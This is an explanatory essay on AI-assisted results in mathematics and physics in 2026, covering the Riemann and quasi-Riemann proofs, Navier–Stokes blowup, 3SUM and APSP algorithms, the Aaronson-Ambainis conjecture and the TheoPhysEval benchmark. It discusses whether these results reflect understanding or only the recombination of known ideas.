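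On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann Hypothesis found with Claude. Kai Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, describes it as 17 million lines of Lean, likely more Lean than people have ever written. The Lean community certified the proof a day later in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), after several independent checkers had accepted it. Mathematicians are still checking a 900-page draft proof that Alessandro Maria Masullo wrote without AI, so a person may also have proved the hypothesis.

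The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move. One of the Millennium Prize problems asks whether a smooth flow can "blow up", with its speed becoming infinite in a finite time. On 8 September OpenAI published a proof that this can happen when a smooth outside force pushes the fluid. Live Science's *Why would you ruin your career?* (2026) reports that about 10,000 AI agents found the proof in 88 hours. On the day of the Riemann announcement, Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster of New York University released a heavily AI-assisted proof that blowup can happen without an outside force.

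Retraction Watch (2026) reports that OpenAI released 722 manuscripts on 6 October, with solutions or progress on 372 problems, and withdrew three of the manuscripts the next day over a sign error. Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *New Math from OpenAI*, says that the model had received about 4,000 problems, so it solved or made progress on roughly 9% of them. That rate is hard to interpret because, although all the problems were unsolved, some may have been open only because few people had tried them.

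### An explained proof: the quasi-Riemann hypothesis

One of the October results settled the quasi-Riemann hypothesis, a weaker version of the Riemann hypothesis. Under the quasi-Riemann hypothesis, no zero has a real part above some fixed number less than 1. In the full hypothesis, that number is 1/2. Before October, mathematicians could not rule out zeros with real parts arbitrarily close to 1.

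Quanta Magazine's *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* (2026) describes how number theorists analyzed the proof. Its ingredients were known, and some of the techniques came from Maksym Radziwiłł and Alexander Dunn, two of the mathematicians who then studied it. The new part was a set of previously unnoticed connections between old concepts. Dunn called it "a surprising synthesis of well-known ideas". Mathematicians had long expected that a proof would need new concepts.

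In the experiment by Yuan and colleagues, a model that knew two functions learned to combine them after reward training. The researchers already knew that a short combination existed. But nobody, including Radziwiłł and Dunn, knew in advance that their techniques could lead to the quasi-Riemann hypothesis.

### How the Riemann proof works

*The architecture of the announced proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (2026), an illustrated guide, divides the proof into one hard estimate and two well-understood steps that follow from it.

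The hard estimate concerns sums over the primes that measure how far the primes stray from their expected pattern. A zero with real part 0.6 would make such a sum swing up and down by an amount that grows like x^0.6, where x is the position on the number line. The estimate shows that, for any small ε, a combination of these sums never rises above x^(1/2 + 9ε) in certain stretches of numbers, which occur however far out one looks. With ε = 0.005, this limit is x^0.545, which the swings from a zero at 0.6 would eventually exceed. So no such zero can exist, and the same argument excludes every real part above 1/2. Zeros come in pairs with real parts mirrored around 1/2, so a zero at 0.4 would imply one at 0.6, and none can lie below 1/2 either.

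Mathematicians already understood the last two steps. The new part is the estimate, which draws on theta lifts, Galois representations and Iwasawa theory, all developed for other purposes.

Nobody has fully explained the estimate, so whether it also contains a new concept is still open. Michael Rubinstein's *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) is a 265-page working guide in the style of ordinary number theory. It reduces the estimate to thirteen hypotheses and proves none of them outright. A new idea would be in the part that people have not yet understood.

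Tony Zador's *An Atlas of the Riemann Proof* compares the Lean versions of five proofs, three by people and two found with AI, to see how widely each ranges across mathematics. The Riemann proof had steps in the most fields, 12 by his measure, and the highest share of links between different fields, 29%. Zador notes that he is not a mathematician and that software assigned the steps to fields, mostly from file names. The proof may also have scored higher because it is 17 million lines long. The comparison would be more convincing if he repeated it with the shortened proof of about 76,000 lines that Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic posted on 25 November.

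### Faster algorithms and quantum computers

The 3SUM problem is to decide whether any three numbers in a list add up to zero. A simple method checks, for each pair, whether the list also contains the number that would cancel their sum, which takes about n² steps for n numbers. The all-pairs shortest paths problem is to find the shortest route between every two places on a map, and the standard method takes about n³ steps for n places. Computer scientists had assumed that nobody could lower either exponent. In *Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP* (2026), Josh Alman and Virginia Vassilevska Williams lowered them to 1.9992 and 2.9995.

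These savings are useless in practice. For a billion numbers, the new exponent saves less than 2% of the steps, before counting overhead. They matter because researchers had used the two assumptions to argue that many other problems are hard too. Years earlier, *Subcubic Equivalences Between Path, Matrix, and Triangle Problems*, by Vassilevska Williams and Williams, had shown that a group of problems either all have faster algorithms than n³ or none do. Finding shortest paths faster therefore speeds up every problem in the group. Researchers also knew that a faster algorithm for a single problem about triangles in networks would refute both assumptions. An internal Anthropic model produced the new proof, according to a note by Vassilevska Williams, and the two authors simplified and strengthened it.

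Earlier work had also set out the open problem behind the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture. Quantum computers can answer some questions after reading exponentially less of the input than an ordinary computer needs, for example when the input hides a repeating pattern. The problem is whether such savings are possible on typical random inputs, which have no pattern to exploit. Scott Aaronson traces it to around 1999 in *The Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture (2008-2019)*.

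The known part of the argument starts with the fact that the quantum computer's chance of answering "yes" is a polynomial in the input bits, with degree at most 2T if the computer reads the input T times. If the polynomial hardly varies from input to input, an ordinary computer can use its average value as an estimate without reading any bits. If it does vary, the ordinary computer could read the bit that affects it most, then repeat the process with what remains. This works only if a polynomial that varies a good deal always has a bit with more than a minute effect, which Aaronson and Andris Ambainis conjectured.

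Nathan Keller and Ohad Klein announced a proof of the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture in 2019 but retracted it when Paata Ivanishvili found an apparently fatal flaw in one lemma. According to The Quantum Insider, a research system at the startup Physical Superintelligence, running a non-public Anthropic model, found a proof in November 2026, on the third day of its run. Scott Aaronson wrote that month that human experts had gone through the proof and understood it. Specialists had failed to prove the missing step, but they had already formulated it and knew what would follow from it.

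### New combinations or new concepts

Terence Tao, a Fields medallist, said in March that proving the Riemann hypothesis would probably need either a new type of mathematics or a connection between areas that nobody had linked. Kai Williams, who quotes the remark, reports that Tao had more recently speculated that an AI-assisted proof might come in 2050. Tao's timing was wrong, but the quasi-Riemann proof and what people understand of the full proof do connect areas that nobody had linked.

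Noam Brown of OpenAI made a similar distinction after the company's Navier–Stokes announcement. The Algorithmic Bridge quotes him as saying that GPT-6 Astra "isn't building new branches of mathematics". OpenAI's first well-known result, in May, disproved a conjecture of Paul Erdős about how often points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. Fields medallist Tim Gowers observed that the model had used highly non-trivial mathematics by people, but he did not think anyone else should get credit for the solution. Kit Yates (2026) is more impressed. In *The fallout from the proof of the Riemann hypothesis*, he thinks this may be mathematics' "Move 37", after a move by AlphaGo in 2016 that commentators first took for a mistake.

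Most of these views are compatible. Experts who have explained AI proofs have so far found new combinations of old ideas, but no new concepts of the kind that start a field. Human mathematicians also work mostly by combining known ideas, so requiring new concepts would exclude nearly all of them too. Hatano and Inagaki asked only whether a person can change a procedure or invent a new one when the usual one fails, and a new combination that settles a question after decades of failed attempts meets that part of their definition. It does not answer Zahavy's doubt about inventing a hypothesis such as general relativity, because a proof starts from a statement that someone else has already written down.

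### Reward training, many attempts and chosen problems

These results don't show what imitation alone can do, because the leading models have all had reward training. A proof checker provides the kind of automatic score that such training needs, as it did for AlphaProof. The models probably learned the techniques they combine by imitating human papers, but nobody has tested how far a model without reward training would get on these problems.

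The systems also made many attempts. Ten thousand agents working for 88 hours is about 100 years of continuous work. With that many attempts, even a rare success becomes likely, as in the pass@256 tests. A checker then picks out the valid proof and so supplies the evaluation that Sutton found missing in generative models. This kind of search is closer to adaptation than pressing every key in an ARC game, because an attempt must be a sensible argument to have any chance of success. However, most of the 4,000 problems in the October release got only one prompt, although one prompt can start a long run.

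People also chose the problems and sometimes guided the work. Anthropic's *Learning more about Claude's mathematical capabilities* (2026) reports that in the summer a staff member told an unreleased version of Claude to make a serious attempt at the Riemann hypothesis. Claude failed to prove it, but raised the proven share of zeros that obey the hypothesis from 41.6% to 67.2%. Mathematicians value the skill of turning a hopeless problem into a related one that can be solved. The resulting paper, which lists Claude as its author, states that Jarred Sumner posed the problem and guided the investigation. According to Quanta Magazine's weekly dispatch *Transformation*, the full proof in November also seems to have required the expertise of the person guiding the model. Alpöge wrote that Claude "far outpaced me near the finish line", which leaves open who was ahead earlier.

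### Where the Navier–Stokes method came from

Scientific American's *OpenAI claims blockbuster math breakthrough amid swirl of controversy* reports that rumours about the origins of OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof were circulating among mathematicians before the company announced it. Buckmaster says that OpenAI took up the method after hearing of his unpublished work with Alpöge. OpenAI denies having seen that work and, according to Live Science, says that the prompts Buckmaster had typed into its coding tool over the preceding two months could not have influenced its model.

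The dispute is about credit, but it also affects how much the proof shows about adaptive expertise. If the agents received a hint about which construction to try, they carried out somebody else's plan, which is still difficult; if not, they also found the plan. The usual protections against contamination help little here, because a date split excludes published answers, but an idea can also reach a system through a conversation, a user's prompts or the wording of the task. Settling the question would take a record of every instruction the agents received and everything used to train the model, which only OpenAI could provide.

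Even on OpenAI's account, the agents had earlier work to draw on. According to Quanta Magazine, Thomas Hou and Guo Luo used computer simulations in 2013 to find a way the related Euler equations, which describe fluids without friction, might blow up inside a cylinder. The idea of looking for a blowup in a carefully arranged flow was therefore already public.

### Physics calculations that nobody had published

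A problem can be unpublished and still need only known methods. *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) contains 50 unpublished calculations collected from specialists in theoretical physics. The paper describes these as "turn-the-crank" problems, which extend an existing result with a known technique. A typical one would take a world expert about a day or less.

In one example, theorists had worked out when the radiation from a certain black hole in five-dimensional space-time starts to carry information back out. The problem is to work this out for four dimensions. The solver has to find the earlier paper, adapt its equations, solve them on a computer while taking care at points where they break down, and get a number from the solution. One of the researchers, who had co-written the earlier paper, needed about a day.

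GPT-6 Astra got 49 of the 50 right, for under $3 each on average. Without web access it still got 92%, as did Claude Opus 5.5, so the models must have memorised a good deal of the physics literature. The open-weight model DeepSeek V4.1 Flash scored 54% with the web and 50% without. Some contributors had used AI tools to work out their own answers, so Chandra and colleagues cannot rule out leaks. After the final runs, they found that two prompts did not fully specify which conventions to use, so the grading key accepts the different conventions the agents chose.

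Astra's 98% score shows that its procedures still work when the parameters change, which the routine experts in Hatano and Inagaki's narrowest examples could not manage. But experienced abacus users can also calculate with numbers they have never seen. The specialists had already turned a physical question into a calculation with one checkable answer, and Chandra and colleagues say this happens only late in research, after somebody has built a theory and asked the right question about it. They add that agents have not yet made a notable breakthrough in theoretical physics.

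Contributors often adapted a published calculation, so the researchers could easily make matched pairs, test models on both the original problem and the altered one, and measure the drop in performance. *PHYRD* (2026) partly does this, with 63 problems that ask for the derivation of a published result and 43 that change the theoretical conditions and specify what has changed.

### Solving a problem and understanding it

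Twenty-five Fields medallists, including Tao, published *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics* on 11 September. They accepted that AI can now solve major problems, but said that solving them is only a proxy for the real goal of understanding, and that the race to solve famous problems as a benchmark harms mathematics. For most of history, solving famous problems was a good proxy for understanding, because anyone who proved a famous conjecture had to understand a great deal, and other people learned from the proof.

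The Riemann proof has largely separated knowing that a theorem is true from understanding why. In *After the heroes*, Neal McBurnett (2026) quotes the mathematician Kevin Buzzard as saying, "At the minute, we don't even know why the theorem is true." Romero (2026), in *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything*, reports that Alpöge tried to produce a readable version, but it passed 250,000 pages and he called it an "unreadable travesty of slop". De Toffoli and Duede, in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*, argue that it hardly deserves to be called a proof, because a proof should give people understanding. That seems too strict, since mathematicians now know that the hypothesis is true and can rely on it. De Toffoli and Duede also admit that human proofs often have gaps and small mistakes, which the Lean proof does not.

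Hatano and Inagaki asked whether the person who has a skill understands it. The first sign they looked for was an explanation, and there is none here that people can follow. But they also accepted the ability to modify a procedure as a sign of understanding, and Claude and its human colleagues cut the proof to less than a hundredth of its length in five days. That suggests some grasp of which parts are necessary, although a system could also shorten a proof a great deal without it, by deleting and rewriting pieces until the checker rejects the result.

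Changing the theorem would be a better test of adaptive expertise. Some functions share the zeta function's mirror symmetry but have zeros off the critical line. The usual explanation is that these functions, unlike zeta, cannot be written as a product over the primes. A solver that understands the proof of the Riemann hypothesis should be able to identify which step fails for such a function and explain why. Because the standard examples are in the literature, a tester would have to construct new ones. The tester would also have to mix them with functions for which the proof works, and ask number theorists the same questions once they have learned the proof.
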